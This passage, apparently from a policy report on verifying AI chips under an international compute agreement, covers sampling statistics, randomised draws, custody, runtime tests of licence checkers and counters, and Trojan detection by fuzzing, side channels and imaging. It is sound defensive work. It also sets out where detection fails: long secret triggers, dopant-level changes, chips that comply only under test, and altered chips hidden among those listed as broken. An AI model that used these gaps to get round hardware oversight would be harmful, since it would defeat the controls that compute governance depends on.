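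A clean sample doesn't prove that a shipment is clean. NAPPO, a plant-health organisation, likewise warns that inspectors can show only that a pest infestation is below a stated level, with a stated confidence. If inspectors examine n chips with a perfect test and find none altered, they can be 95 per cent confident that the altered fraction of the shipment is below about 3/n. If 3,000 chips from a shipment of a million pass, the shipment could still contain nearly 1,000 altered chips.

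### Checking the one-in-a-thousand proposal

Aarne and Petrie suggest testing a random sample of finished guarantee devices, for example one in every thousand. They calculate that a batch of 1,000 compromised devices would then have a 63 per cent chance of being caught. Their arithmetic is right, since the chance that at least one of the devices enters the sample is 1 − 0.999^1,000, or 0.632. Their footnote mistakenly describes this expression as the chance that none of them does.

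The 63 per cent figure assumes that every sampled device goes through a test that would reveal the change. But Aarne and Petrie also suggest saving money by doing the most expensive steps, such as thorough imaging, on only some of the sample. If only imaging can reveal the change, and inspectors image a tenth of the sampled devices, they image one device in 10,000. Their chance of catching the batch then falls to 1 − 0.9999^1,000, or about 9.5 per cent.

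Inspectors should therefore calculate a separate detection probability for each kind of alteration, counting only the chips that undergo a test that can find it. They could choose some chips for imaging based on odd behavior in cheaper tests, but they should also choose a fixed number at random, because a well-designed Trojan does not show up in those tests.

Even a low probability of detection may deter cheating. Huber (2026), in *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation*, studies how to check thousands of satellites for hidden nuclear warheads. If inspectors examine a tenth of the satellites with a test that recognises a warhead 90 per cent of the time, a state that has hidden five warheads faces a 37 per cent chance of discovery. Huber thinks this may be enough to deter it, even though a clean result gives other states only weak assurance. The IAEA accepts a 20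 per cent detection probability for some less important checks and reserves its 90 per cent goal for plutonium and highly enriched uranium.

For chips, the strength of this argument depends on who is cheating. A foundry that sells worldwide could lose most of its customers over one confirmed backdoor, so a 37 per cent risk of being caught, or even 10 per cent, might deter it. The same risk might not deter a government that expects the altered chips to give it a decisive lead in AI before anyone finds out.

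### Allowing for tests that miss

So far, nearly all of these sample sizes assume a perfect test. If a test recognises an altered chip with probability q, the chance that a random chip is both altered and recognised is q × f, and the formula becomes:

> detection probability ≈ 1 − (1 − qf)^n

Huber's formula for satellites, 1 − (1 − qs)^D, applies the same idea to the sampled share. If the offender has altered one chip in a thousand, a 95 per cent chance of detection requires a sample of 2,995 chips with a perfect test, about 3,330 with a test that recognises 90 per cent of altered chips, and about 5,990 with one that recognises half. A moderately unreliable test can therefore still work with a larger sample, as long as its mistakes are independent of one another.

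A test's misses may not be independent from one chip to the next. Some misses are due to bad luck, such as a speck of dust over the altered transistor, and examining another altered chip gives a new chance of seeing the change. But a dopant-level Trojan doesn't alter the wiring, so photographs of the wiring will miss it in every chip, no matter how many chips inspectors draw or how often they repeat the inspection.

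The parties can add this possibility to the formula. If b is the chance that the method is blind to the change in every chip, then:

> detection probability ≈ (1 − b) × [1 − (1 − qf)^n]

However large the sample, the probability of detection can't exceed 1 − b, where b is the probability that a foundry has found a change the parties' microscope can't see. If they put b at 20 per cent, they can't honestly claim more than 80 per cent detection. Nobody can measure b properly, because it depends on tricks the inspectors haven't thought of. The parties could lower it by examining the same chips with methods that rely on different physical effects, which would help more than examining a larger sample with one method.

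They can at least measure q for known kinds of change, by hiding deliberately altered chips among the samples and counting how many the laboratory finds. *Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming*, a set of workshop notes on the Flashbots forum, suggests this as a defence against lazy testers. The manufacturer would commit to a list of the planted chips beforehand and reveal it afterwards. One drawback, according to the notes, is that having the manufacturer make altered chips could itself create opportunities for an attacker. The parties would have to account for every altered chip and make sure none reached a customer.

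### Listing the chips and dividing them into groups

A random draw covers only the chips on the list it is drawn from. If the factory can leave chips off that list, it can leave off all the altered ones. So inspectors should start by counting the wafers that enter the factory, then account for every die that comes out, including those the factory records as scrap. Otherwise a worker could record a thousand altered dies as defective and sell them to an accomplice.

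The inspectors would then divide the list into strata, groups of similar items that they sample separately. The IAEA groups nuclear material by its physical and chemical characteristics. Inspectors would naturally group chips by factory, mask set and production lot, because an offender can most easily alter chips that go through the same machines together. If they sample from every group, they can't miss a whole factory or mask set by chance.

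Drawing one chip from each production lot can give inspectors a much better chance of sampling an altered lot than drawing the same number without regard to lots. A lot usually has 25 wafers, each with about sixty H100-sized dies, so it yields about 1,500 chips, ignoring defects. A million chips would then come from about 670 lots. Suppose a foundry uses altered masks for one complete lot. Inspectors who draw 670 chips from the whole million without regard to lots have a 63 per cent chance of picking at least one from the altered lot, while those who draw one chip from each lot are certain to pick one from it.

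Drawing one chip per lot loses most of its advantage if the foundry alters only one wafer in the lot, because the chance of drawing a chip from that wafer is only 4 per cent. Drawing one chip from every wafer would guarantee that the sample includes an altered chip, but would take nearly 17,000 chips. A packager who swaps individual dies could scatter them so widely that no grouping would help. Inspectors also depend on the foundry's records to know which lot each chip came from, unless they have watched production. They should therefore choose a sample large enough to find scattered altered chips, then spread it across the lots.

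### A draw that neither side controls

If the factory could predict the draw, it would make sure that the altered chips weren't in it. If the inspectors could control the draw, the factory might suspect them of choosing chips that they had tampered with, or chips whose secrets they wanted. The workshop notes recommend a public randomness beacon, a service that publishes fresh random numbers at regular intervals. Two states could also produce a random number together:

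1. The factory finalises the list of serial numbers, and both sides sign its hash.
2. Each side chooses a large random number in secret and gives the other a hash of it.
3. Once both have the hashes, they reveal their numbers and check them against the hashes.
4. They combine the two numbers bit by bit. The result is unpredictable as long as at least one side chose its number at random.
5. Software hashes the result together with each serial number. Within each stratum, the chips with the lowest hashes form the sample.

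Anyone with the list and the two numbers can repeat the last step and get the same chips. The factory has to finalise the list before it learns the random numbers, because otherwise it could rearrange the serial numbers until none of the altered chips would be drawn.

The third step has a weakness, because the side that reveals its number last can work out the sample beforehand. If it doesn't like the result, it can blame a computer failure and ask for a new draw. If an inspection has a 95 per cent chance of catching an offender, allowing one restart would raise the offender's chance of escaping from 5 per cent to nearly 10. The agreement should treat a refusal to reveal a number as a failed inspection.

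A beacon avoids this problem because neither side has a number to hold back, but both have to trust whoever runs it. China might not accept one run by a US agency, but a beacon such as drand, which organisations in several countries run together, might be more acceptable. The two sides could also roll dice in front of a camera, which would be slower but easier to explain to politicians.

Inspectors should also be able to pick some chips deliberately, for instance after a tip from an employee. The workshop notes suggest letting whistleblowers name suspicious chips if they put down a deposit, presumably to discourage false reports. A deposit seems a bad idea for a treaty, since an engineer who knows about an altered lot may not have the money. Deliberately chosen chips should not count toward the random sample, because the formulas above apply only to chips drawn at random.

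### Getting the right chips to the laboratory

Inspectors should draw chips after packaging, final testing and key loading. If they drew bare dies from the foundry, they would learn nothing about what the packager did next. The drawback is that the laboratory has to take the package apart before it can image the die.

Guarantee processors may need an additional draw before they are sealed into their tamper-proof enclosures. The IAEA similarly requires its inspectors to verify spent nuclear fuel with a high detection probability before it goes into dry storage casks, because the fuel is hard to reach afterwards.

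The most obvious way for the factory to cheat at this stage is to give inspectors a clean chip labelled with the serial number of an altered one. To make the swap, the factory needs time and access to the chips. Inspectors can deny it both by sealing the whole stock before the draw, announcing the serial numbers only once they are in the warehouse, and taking the chips immediately. They should also have each chip sign a random message with its private key and check the signature against the chip's registered identity. This check is useful but not conclusive, because a factory that kept copies of the keys could load the matching one into a clean chip.

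From then on, a chain of custody has to show that the chip in the laboratory is the one from the warehouse. Each side puts its own numbered seal on the container, and both photograph the seals. Everyone who takes over the container signs for it and records the time, place and seal numbers. The laboratory opens it only with both sides present. Aarne and Petrie would use highly secure tamper-evident packaging for the samples and for every shipment between facilities. Seals are routine in nuclear inspections. Baker reports that the IAEA checked 25,000 of them for tampering in 2019 and 2020. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* raises the more unusual idea of having drones from several countries follow chips in transit.

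Custody is hardest to maintain once the laboratory starts taking the chip apart, because a half-destroyed chip can no longer answer an electronic challenge to confirm its identity. The workshop notes suggest identifying it by a watermark in the hardware, but say the idea needs more work. In the meantime, the inspectors could film the dismantling without a break, starting with the chip's last electronic identity check. The notes also suggest analysing chips in public, as in some vote recounts, though a chipmaker would probably object to showing its layout to an audience.

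The choice of laboratory should be random too. Aarne and Petrie propose randomly assigning the chips from each production line to different testing facilities, so that an offender can't ensure its altered chips go to the one laboratory it has bribed. If one of four laboratories is corrupt and passes every chip, the effect is the same as reducing q by a quarter, and a sample one-third larger makes up for it. If all the chips from one factory went to the corrupt laboratory, no sample would be large enough to catch the altered ones.

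### Drawing again from data centres

Testing chips drawn at the factory can't detect changes made after delivery, and it can't make use of better tests invented later. Both are reasons to draw some chips again once they are in use.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), a proposal for checking rules on AI training, describes how such visits could work. The inspectors name particular chips from a registry, and the owner has to produce them. The inspectors first check that each serial number matches, which shows that the owner has produced the right chip and hasn't secretly resold it. They can examine the chips at the data centre, or have the servers taken to a neutral site after the owner removes sensitive parts such as storage drives.

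It estimates that, in a world with 10 million fast AI chips, inspectors would need to examine about 232,000 chips a year to have a 90 per cent chance of catching a training run of about 10²⁵ calculations within 30 days. If each inspector examined 1,000 chips a year, this would take 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the IAEA had in 2021. But these inspectors would only read activity records and look for physical damage. Imaging a chip takes far longer and destroys it, so only a small part of the sample could be imaged, and the agreement would have to say who pays for the replacements.

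An owner might try to avoid an inspection by saying that the requested chip has just left for another site. Baker suggests requiring each facility to keep a chip for a minimum time after receiving it, similar to an IAEA arrangement called "mailbox declarations". He also recommends visits at random times and at short notice.

Broken chips are a bigger loophole. Suppose an owner has a million chips, 1,000 of them altered, and can excuse up to 1 per cent, or 10,000, as lost or thrown away. It could list all the altered chips among the 10,000, and inspectors would never see one. An owner who can't produce a sampled chip should therefore have to show its remains, or the chip should count as a failure. Aarne and Petrie would send failed devices to a trusted facility for destruction.

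Several owners may also work together, each contributing a few altered chips to the same training run. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* suggests treating them all as one owner and sampling from the world's whole stock of chips. This takes many more samples, so it is probably practical only for the largest training runs.

### Sending chips to buyers at random

A buyer could sample its own delivery, but the result would satisfy only the buyer. According to the workshop notes, a manufacturer and a buyer may be working together, and the buyer has to convince others that its chips are sound. An offending state would willingly accept altered chips and report that it had found nothing wrong.

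Aarne and Petrie propose giving each customer as random a collection of devices as possible, so that nobody can buy up a compromised batch. The joint draw that picks the samples could also assign chips to customers. Random assignment would make a plot between a foundry and a buyer much harder. Suppose the buyer needs 800 altered chips and takes a tenth of the factory's output. If the foundry can choose which chips to send, it has to alter only 800, and a perfect test of one chip in a thousand has a 55 per cent chance of finding one. If the chips are assigned at random, the foundry has to alter about 8,000 for 800 to reach the buyer. The same sample is then almost certain to include at least one altered chip, and about 7,200 go to other customers, some of whom may examine them.

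Mixing chips for domestic and foreign buyers would also prevent a state that makes chips from sending sound ones abroad and keeping altered ones for itself. But it wouldn't stop a chipmaker that wanted altered chips in as many countries as possible, because the trigger that Ashok and colleagues describe works wherever the chips end up. Mixing also requires several customers for the same product. Google designs its AI chips for its own data centres, and Nvidia made the H20 for China alone, so inspectors would need a larger sample for chips like these.

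## Testing sampled chips while they run

Unlike imaging, tests on a running chip usually leave it in working order, so a factory could put every chip through them. Aarne and Petrie want someone other than the manufacturer, such as an international body or several member states, to test every guarantee processor this way.

Testing every chip removes the risk that a sample happens to include no altered ones. If the shipment contained 800 altered chips, as in the sample claim, a test that detected only one altered chip in a hundred would have a 99.97 per cent chance of detecting at least one, provided its misses were independent from chip to chip.

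### Testing the licence checker, keys and counter

Testers would first check whether the governance mechanism works. They would need the licence issuer's help, because only the issuer can sign valid test licences.

| Test | What the tester does | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Valid licence | Loads a small allowance and runs a job of known size | The chip runs, counts correctly and stops at the limit |
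| Expired or used licence | Loads a licence after its expiry date, or reloads one with no allowance left | The chip refuses both |
| Forged licence | Changes one bit, signs with the wrong key, or presents another chip's licence | The chip refuses all three |
| Rollback | Tries to install older firmware that the design house really did sign | The chip refuses, even after a loss of power |
| Debugging access | Connects to every test port and tries to unlock it | The ports stay closed to anyone the parties haven't listed |
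| Identity | Sends a fresh random number for the chip to sign | The signature fits the registered key, and no other chip has that key |
| Tampering | Opens the enclosure, or pushes the voltage or temperature out of range | The device erases its keys and stops working |

The counter needs the most varied tests. AI chips calculate in several number formats, often in separate circuits, and if the counter didn't record one format, an operator could use it to train a model without using up the allowance. Testers should also cut the power at different points, such as just before the chip saves a new count, to see whether the old allowance comes back.

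Mistakes are common at the edges of a rule, so it makes sense to concentrate tests there. *SoK* (Abarajithan, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a review of 52 automated tools for testing hardware, describes how OpenTitan's engineers test a block that controls access to memory. The tests choose addresses at random, with 98 per cent of the weight on a chosen range and its surroundings and 2 per cent on the extreme ends of the address space. A model of the correct behaviour predicts each response. These tests run in simulation, before manufacturing, but inspectors could similarly cluster their licence tests on a finished chip around the expiry time and the last few units of allowance.

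Old firmware carries a genuine signature, so a chip can't reject it by checking the signature alone. The chip also needs a permanent record of the oldest version it may accept, usually stored in fuses, which are tiny links that it can burn but never restore. Islam, Tabassum and colleagues report in *Security Verification of Microelectronic Systems with Integrated AI Accelerators* that Nvidia built the H100 to resist rollback to old firmware and replayed messages, and to produce cryptographic evidence of its own state. Inspectors would have to test these features themselves, because the claims about them come from the manufacturer.

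Unlike the other tests, the tampering test leaves the chip unusable. Aarne and Petrie would run it only on the small random sample. Inspectors should also check that the enclosure isn't too sensitive. If a bumpy lorry journey could destroy a chip, owners could blame transport for any chip they couldn't produce in working order.

Someone could also design a chip to comply with the rules only during tests, as Volkswagen did with its diesel cars and emissions limits. Testers should therefore mix licence tests into ordinary AI workloads, and run them on the boards and at the speeds that data centres use.

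### Finding the cause of a failure

Suppose a sampled chip accepts an expired licence. The cause may be the circuit, the firmware or the one-time settings that the factory burned into the fuses. Only the firmware is easy to replace, so the parties need to know which it is. Testers could narrow down the cause like this:

1. They copy the firmware and read the fuse settings before changing anything, to preserve the evidence.
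2. They install the approved firmware and repeat the test. If the chip now refuses the licence, the old firmware was probably to blame.
3. If the fault remains, they compare the fuse settings with the approved list. The factory may have left the chip in a test mode, for example.
4. If the settings are correct, they feed the same inputs to a simulation of the approved design. If the simulation also accepts the licence, the design reviewers missed a flaw. If it doesn't, the silicon probably differs from the design.
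5. They test more chips. A random defect usually affects one or a few, while an altered mask affects every chip printed from it.

Testers should load the firmware from outside the chip, by a route that doesn't depend on the software already on it. They shouldn't rely on the chip to report which firmware it is running, because someone could have altered the chip to report the approved version's hash regardless of what it runs.

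A chip's history can also help indicate whether its circuit or its firmware was changed. In *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale*, Thummala, Winton and colleagues (2026) consider circuit changes most plausible during design or manufacturing. Firmware changes are more plausible during programming, repair or refurbishment, when legitimate reprogramming can hide an unauthorised change.

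*RISCover* (Thomas, García Arribas and colleagues, 2025) reports both hardware and software faults in eight commercial processors that use RISC-V, an open instruction set. On one board, a firmware bug made some instructions store −1 when they should have stored 0. On the C910 and C920, two processors from the Chinese company T-Head, an ordinary program could write data of its choice anywhere in physical memory and so take over the machine. This flaw, named GhostWrite, is in the processor, but recent versions of Linux block it by disabling a group of instructions. So when a software update fixes a problem, the cause may still be in the hardware.

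Thomas and colleagues also found, through tests on a working chip, that the C910's hardware differs from the source design its maker released. They don't suggest sabotage, but treaty inspectors would be looking for this kind of mismatch.

### Random tests and the size of a trigger

Thomas and colleagues discovered GhostWrite by fuzzing, or feeding a system large numbers of random inputs and watching for unexpected behaviour. Their software generates short sequences of instructions, favouring those that real programs seldom use, and runs each sequence on several processors. The results should be identical, so a person investigates whenever one processor's result differs from the majority. The team found bugs within seconds or minutes. *SiliFuzz* (2021) also describes comparing processors on identical inputs, but to find defective ones already in service.

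Fuzzing has exposed a real hardware backdoor. Quarkslab (2024), a French security company, found through "quick fuzzing" that the FM11RF08S, a contactless-card chip that Shanghai Fudan Microelectronics released in 2020, would accept an unknown key. The company recovered the key by another method and found that it worked on every card of that model. Anyone who knows the key can extract a card's other keys in a few minutes. Quarkslab found the cards in many hotels in the United States, Europe and India.

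Fuzzing probably worked there because such a card has few commands to try, and it responded visibly to the hidden one. A circuit that waits for one particular 64-bit value is much harder to find. There are 2⁶⁴ possible values, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, and a year has about 3.16 × 10⁷ seconds. A tester who tried a billion values a second for a year would cover this share of them:

> (10⁹ × 3.16 × 10⁷) ÷ 2⁶⁴ ≈ 0.0017, or 0.17 per cent

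| Length of trigger | Time to try every value at a billion a second |
|---|---|
| 32 bits | 4 seconds |
| 48 bits | 3 days |
| 64 bits | 585 years |
| 80 bits | 38 million years |

Dividing the search for a 64-bit trigger among 1,000 chips would shorten it to about seven months. But each extra bit doubles the work, so a saboteur could cancel out that speedup by making the trigger ten bits longer. A trigger might also require several values in the right order, and four 32-bit values in a row are as hard to guess as one 128-bit value.

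A billion a second is also an optimistic rate. Thomas and colleagues reached at most 59,205 instructions a second on one processor core. At that rate, trying every 32-bit value would take about 20 hours and every 64-bit value nearly 10 million years.

Testers who activate a backdoor's trigger still have to notice its effect. Abarajithan and colleagues argue that testers find only the failures they can both produce and recognise in the time available. If the trigger made the chip leak a key through slight changes in its power use, a tester who checked only the chip's outputs would record a pass.

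### Aiming at rare events

Directed tests focus on conditions that a saboteur would be likely to choose as triggers, which may well be events that seldom happen inside the chip. In *COVERT*, Hasan, Paria and colleagues (2026) developed a way to provoke such events in a processor whose design the tester can't see.

The researchers ran ordinary programs on a simulation of an open-source processor, mor1kx Cappuccino, and measured how often each internal signal changed or took its less common value. An AI model, GPT-4.1 mini, then described the event behind each signal and wrote a short program to cause it. If the program failed, the model received the error report and tried again. Processors with the same instruction set share many of these events, so programs written for an open design should also work on a closed one.

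Hasan and colleagues then ran about 360 of these programs on each of two other open-source processors, which stood in for closed products. On Marocchino, which has the same instruction set as the first processor, the programs set off 253 of the 304 events at or below a rarity threshold of 5 per cent, or 83 per cent. On PicoRV32, a simpler processor with a different instruction set, they set off 86 of 101. For triggers that combine several events, coverage on Marocchino ranged from about 60 per cent in the part that fetches instructions to nearly 100 per cent in the parts that decode them and do arithmetic.

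All of this took place in simulation, not on manufactured chips, and the percentages are for triggers reached, not Trojans detected. The threshold is also lenient. In a chip with a billion clock ticks a second, a condition that holds 5 per cent of the time holds for 50 million ticks every second, which a careful saboteur would consider far too often for a trigger. Hasan and colleagues also left out signals in the first processor that never changed while the ordinary programs ran, and a saboteur might prefer those.

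Treaty inspectors could look for rare events in the approved netlist, while the buyers that COVERT is meant for have to guess them from a similar design. This should improve the inspectors' coverage of triggers that a foundry builds from existing signals, but it wouldn't help them guess a secret 64-bit trigger value.

### Looking for physical side effects

A hidden circuit has physical effects even if nothing triggers it. Its transistors leak a little current, and its connections slightly delay the signals they tap. Some of its parts may switch every clock cycle. In side-channel comparison, testers run the same program on a sampled chip and on a reference, then compare their power use, timing or electromagnetic emissions.

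In *PATCH-FFT*, Senevirathne and Rezaei (2026) tested this on eight Trojans that leak the key of an AES encryption circuit. They converted each power recording into a spectrum, which shows how strongly the power fluctuates at each frequency, and trained an AI model to tell recordings of clean circuits from those of altered ones. With the Trojans dormant, the model was right 89.6 per cent of the time on average, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing. It scored 100 per cent on a Trojan with a counter that runs all the time, but only 77.3 per cent on one that leaks the key through tiny changes in current.

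An inspector would have a harder task than Senevirathne and Rezaei, who trained a separate model for each Trojan on labelled recordings of that Trojan. Inspectors won't have examples of a backdoor they haven't found. The recordings for each Trojan also came from a single rewirable chip, or FPGA, so they didn't include differences between chips. When Senevirathne and Rezaei simulated such differences by distorting the recordings, accuracy on dormant Trojans fell to 86.9 per cent at 10 per cent distortion and to 80.4 per cent at 20 per cent.

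Real differences between chips are a serious problem, because no two have exactly the same transistors. A circuit that recognises a 64-bit value needs roughly 1,000 transistors, about one in every 80 million on an H100. If the idle power of sound chips varies by 5 per cent, that variation is about four million times larger than the hidden circuit's share. Repeating the measurement averages out instrument noise but not the differences between chips, which are the same every time.

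Testers can reduce the problem by grouping chips according to which faulty areas the factory has switched off, and by keeping the temperature, voltage and firmware constant. An AI chip also contains more than a hundred copies of its main processing block, so testers could compare each copy with its neighbours, which tend to have similar transistors. The chip probably has only one licence checker, however, so there would be no other copy to compare it with.

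Thummala and colleagues trained a detector only on recordings from a clean microcontroller, which is more realistic because it requires no examples of tampering. They tested it on altered firmware, not altered circuits. With the threshold set to flag 1 per cent of clean recordings, the detector caught 93.2 per cent of recordings from firmware with four malicious changes. For individual changes, it caught 99.8 per cent of recordings with an added delay, 52.6 per cent with a corrupted output bit, and none with a hidden command that the test program never used.

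The detector's failure on the hidden command is unsurprising, since the malicious code never ran, but its score of 0 is odd. On a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation, a 0 means that the detector rated every recording from the altered firmware as more normal than every clean one. Thummala and colleagues call this chance level, which would be 0.5. The detector must have picked up a consistent difference between the two sets, perhaps a drift in the equipment, and the same kind of difference may have inflated its successes. All the recordings came from one device in one session.

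### The quantum diamond microscope

A small circuit's current is hard to detect in a measurement of the whole chip's power, so some researchers measure one area at a time. In 2022 Ashok and colleagues used a quantum diamond microscope to map the magnetic fields above a chip. They opened the package and placed a thin diamond, about 4 millimetres square, on the silicon. The diamond contains defects that glow red under green laser light, and their brightness at certain microwave frequencies depends on the local magnetic field. A camera recorded the glow over one to five minutes as an image of 600 by 600 pixels, each about 6 micrometres across. The image mainly showed currents in the wires that supply power.

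Ashok and colleagues took 80 images of each circuit. A neural network learned to compress each image into a few numbers, and software grouped images with similar numbers, without using labels that showed which circuits contained Trojans. On four AES circuits with Trojans from the TrustHub collection, the method classified 87 per cent of images correctly on average. It was less reliable on smaller Trojans that the team designed, where it missed 36.8 per cent of the images of altered circuits.

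The smallest TrustHub trigger the microscope detected was 0.5 per cent of the size of the circuit. That trigger lay outside the diamond's field of view, so the microscope must have detected the wiring and power supply leading to it. On an H100, 0.5 per cent would be 400 million transistors. The detection limit may not grow in proportion to the chip, since the microscope examines a small area at a time, but these experiments are still far from detecting a 1,000-transistor trigger.

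Covering an H100's die would take about 60 images. AI chips are also normally mounted face down, which puts the silicon between the diamond and the wires. Ashok and colleagues say that extra distance blurs the image. They used one type of FPGA and left variation between chips to a later study.

### Where to get a trusted reference chip

Testing a sampled chip by comparison requires a reference known to be sound, but the suspect foundry made all the chips. A simulation can roughly predict how a sound chip should behave, but it can't reproduce the physical variations of real silicon. Earlier chips from the same foundry may not be sound either.

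Ashok and colleagues suggest sorting many chips into groups by their magnetic images, then taking apart one chip from each group to compare it with the layout. If that chip is sound, they assume the rest of its group is too. This would work well if the foundry had altered some of the chips in a way that clearly changed their images. If the Trojan were too small to affect the grouping, altered and sound chips would end up together, and the inspectors might take apart a sound one and clear them all. If every chip had the same Trojan, there would be only one group, and sorting wouldn't help.

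Inspectors should record a chip's power use, timing and emissions before they take it apart. If imaging later shows that the chip matches its layout, those recordings can serve as the reference for the rest of the shipment. Inspectors would need recordings from many such chips to learn how much the measurements vary among chips that match their layout.

*Reference-Free EM Validation Flow for Detecting Triggered Hardware Trojans* (2026) describes a method that needs no reference chip. Software sorts recordings of electromagnetic emissions into groups and calculates the confidence that the groups differ. The method separated normal from altered behaviour in AES circuits with four different Trojans, but only when the Trojans were active. Testers would therefore have to hit the trigger first, so the earlier estimate of 585 years applies here too.

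### What a pass is worth on an AI chip

No one seems to have published a test of these methods on a Trojan planted in a physical chip the size of an AI chip. In a 2025 review of security testing for AI hardware, Islam and colleagues found no comprehensive standard platform for assessing its vulnerabilities. Most of the research they reviewed concerns graphics processors, and newer designs such as Google's TPUs have had little attention. Companies mainly rely on penetration testing, in which experts try to break into a finished chip, and the results depend heavily on the experts' skill.

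Results from small circuits may not carry over to AI chips. The TrustHub Trojans are large compared with the circuits around them, and Ashok and colleagues note that most published methods can already detect them. Recordings from an AES circuit are easy to line up because the circuit repeats one short job, while an AI chip has billions of transistors doing different things at once. Most of these experiments also used a single device, so they provide little evidence that the methods can tell an altered chip from an unusual but sound one.

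A pass on the licence tests supports a fairly strong but narrow claim that this chip, with this firmware and these settings, responded correctly to the listed inputs. It is good evidence against broken counters, open test ports and missing rollback protection, all of which would make cheating easy. A pass on random and directed tests makes short or careless triggers less likely, but it is almost no evidence against a trigger that uses a secret 64-bit value.

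Passing side-channel tests means only that the chip showed no difference large enough for the equipment to detect. Inspectors could estimate the smallest detectable difference on the AI chip itself by switching small, known circuits on and off and checking whether their instruments register the change. If they can't detect a known block of 100,000 transistors, they can't use these tests to rule out a hidden block of 1,000.

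Aarne and Petrie would also let outside security researchers obtain randomly selected devices and try new attacks on them. This would help because official testers will tend to run tests they already know, and a saboteur may know those tests too.

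## Imaging sampled chips and comparing them with the layout

A hidden circuit triggered by a secret value can pass every test run on the chip, but it still takes up space on the silicon. Flashbots estimates that checking for a specific 64-bit value takes more than 100 logic gates. Inspectors can look for gates added by a foundry, even without knowing what triggers the circuit, by photographing the chip and comparing the pictures with the approved layout.

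Inspectors usually image chips with a scanning electron microscope, which sweeps a narrow beam of electrons across a surface. It can show details a few nanometres wide, according to *New X-ray world record* (2024), a release from the Paul Scherrer Institute, a Swiss research centre. But electrons don't travel far into a chip, so the microscope shows only the surface. To see the transistors, inspectors have to remove everything that covers them, which destroys the chip.

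### From a chip to a list of suspicious cells

In 2023 Puschner, Moos and colleagues, in *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, carried out this kind of inspection on four chips and published the images, reduced design files and code. Most of the team worked in Bochum, Germany. Their procedure has seven steps:

1. **Thin the chip from the back.** The standard cells lie at the bottom of the chip, beneath the metal wiring, so the back is the shortest way in. A computer-controlled milling machine removes most of the material, and a chemical, choline hydroxide, etches away the rest of the silicon.
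2. **Photograph it.** The microscope takes several thousand pictures of the exposed cells.
3. **Stitch the pictures together.** Software matches the overlapping edges and joins the pictures into one large image.
4. **Align the image with the layout.** Software reads the position of every cell from the GDSII file. The image shows the chip from behind, so the team has to flip and rotate it to match. In the study, stitching errors had also turned the image into a slight trapezoid. The team corrected this in the way that a phone straightens a photo of a page taken at an angle.
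5. **Cut out each cell.** Software crops the image around every cell and labels the crop with the cell type that the layout gives for that position.
6. **Compare.** Software flags any cell that doesn't look like its label.
7. **Recheck by hand.** A person looks at each flagged cell and decides whether it is a real difference or a flaw in the image.

The comparison software checks for added cells and replaced cells in different ways. A finished layout has gaps between its working cells, which the design software fills with filler cells that do no computing. Someone who adds a gate will probably put it in one of these gaps. Working cells contain vias, small vertical metal connections that appear in the images as bright dots. To find added cells, the comparison software therefore searches for bright dots of the right size wherever the layout shows filler.

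To find replaced cells, the software compares one example of each cell type with every other cell that has the same label. If the match is poor, it also compares the pattern of vias.

The layout shows which cells should look alike, so inspectors can compare them with one another. This partly solves the problem of finding a trusted reference chip, because the chip serves as its own reference. But if the foundry had changed the inside of a cell type everywhere it appears, all the examples would still match. Inspectors should therefore also compare one example of each type with the drawing in the approved cell library. A library typically has only a few hundred types, so people could do this by hand.

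AI chips are mounted face down, which helps inspectors because the back of the silicon is on top once they remove the cooling parts.

### Forty changes on four chips

To test the procedure, the researchers split into two teams. The Red Team made ten changes per chip at random positions, and the Blue Team tried to find them without knowing exactly what to look for.

Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* explains that the Red Team couldn't add anything to finished silicon, so it altered the design files instead. The team had both the files and the chips because Thorben Moos had designed the chips during doctoral research and had them manufactured. A working cell on the chip looks like an addition if the altered file shows filler in its place, and like a replacement if the file gives the wrong cell type. Each chip had four apparent additions and six apparent replacements.

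| | 90 nm chip | 65 nm chip | 40 nm chip | 28 nm chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Area examined | 2.09 mm² | 1.85 mm² | 1.05 mm² | 0.96 mm² |
| Added cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Replaced cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False positives, added cells | 0 | 0 | 4 | 17 |
| False positives, replaced cells | 136 | 6 | 11 | 343 |
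| Imaging time | 34 hours | 23 hours | 53 hours | 36 hours |
| Computing time | 2 hours | 3 hours | 5 hours | 4 hours |

The Blue Team found 37 of the 40 changes among 3.41 million cells. The three it missed were all replaced cells on the 28 nm chip. Sizes in nanometres are names for manufacturing processes, and smaller numbers mean smaller transistors.

Changing the files is a fair way to test the comparison, because altering the file produces the same mismatch as altering the chip. It is a weaker test of whether inspectors would catch a real saboteur, because the Red Team chose positions at random, while a saboteur could choose changes that are hard to see. However, a working Trojan would probably need several changed cells, and inspectors would need to recognise only one of them to become suspicious.

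The detection rate for replaced cells at 28 nm is also very uncertain, because finding three out of six is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 12 to 88 per cent.

The software wrongly flagged about one cell in 6,600. Real changes were much rarer, so it raised 14 false alarms for every change it found. On the 28 nm chip it flagged 367 cells, only seven of which had actually been changed. If a person needed a minute to check each one, this would take about six hours, which is manageable for a chip of this size.

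Dirt affected 161 cells. Researchers at Ruhr University Bochum note that a speck of dust or a hair can cover a whole row of cells on the 28 nm chip. They expect better results from a clean room and from microscopes made for photographing chips. Treaty inspectors should also record which cells they couldn't see, so that those cells aren't counted as verified. They could check the same position on another sampled chip, though this helps only if the foundry altered both chips in the same way.

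The sampling formulas use the chance of recognising an altered chip, which can be much higher than the chance of recognising one altered cell. Suppose the software has an independent 50 per cent chance of missing each altered cell. If a foundry has added a 100-gate trigger, the chance that the software misses all 100 gates is about 1 in 10³⁰. If the foundry has replaced only one cell, the altered chip has a 50 per cent chance of passing. Imaging is therefore good at detecting the added circuitry that a long secret trigger requires, but less reliable at detecting very small replacements.

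Puschner and colleagues assume that the layout itself contains no backdoor, which the separate design review would have to establish.

### A better method for the same images

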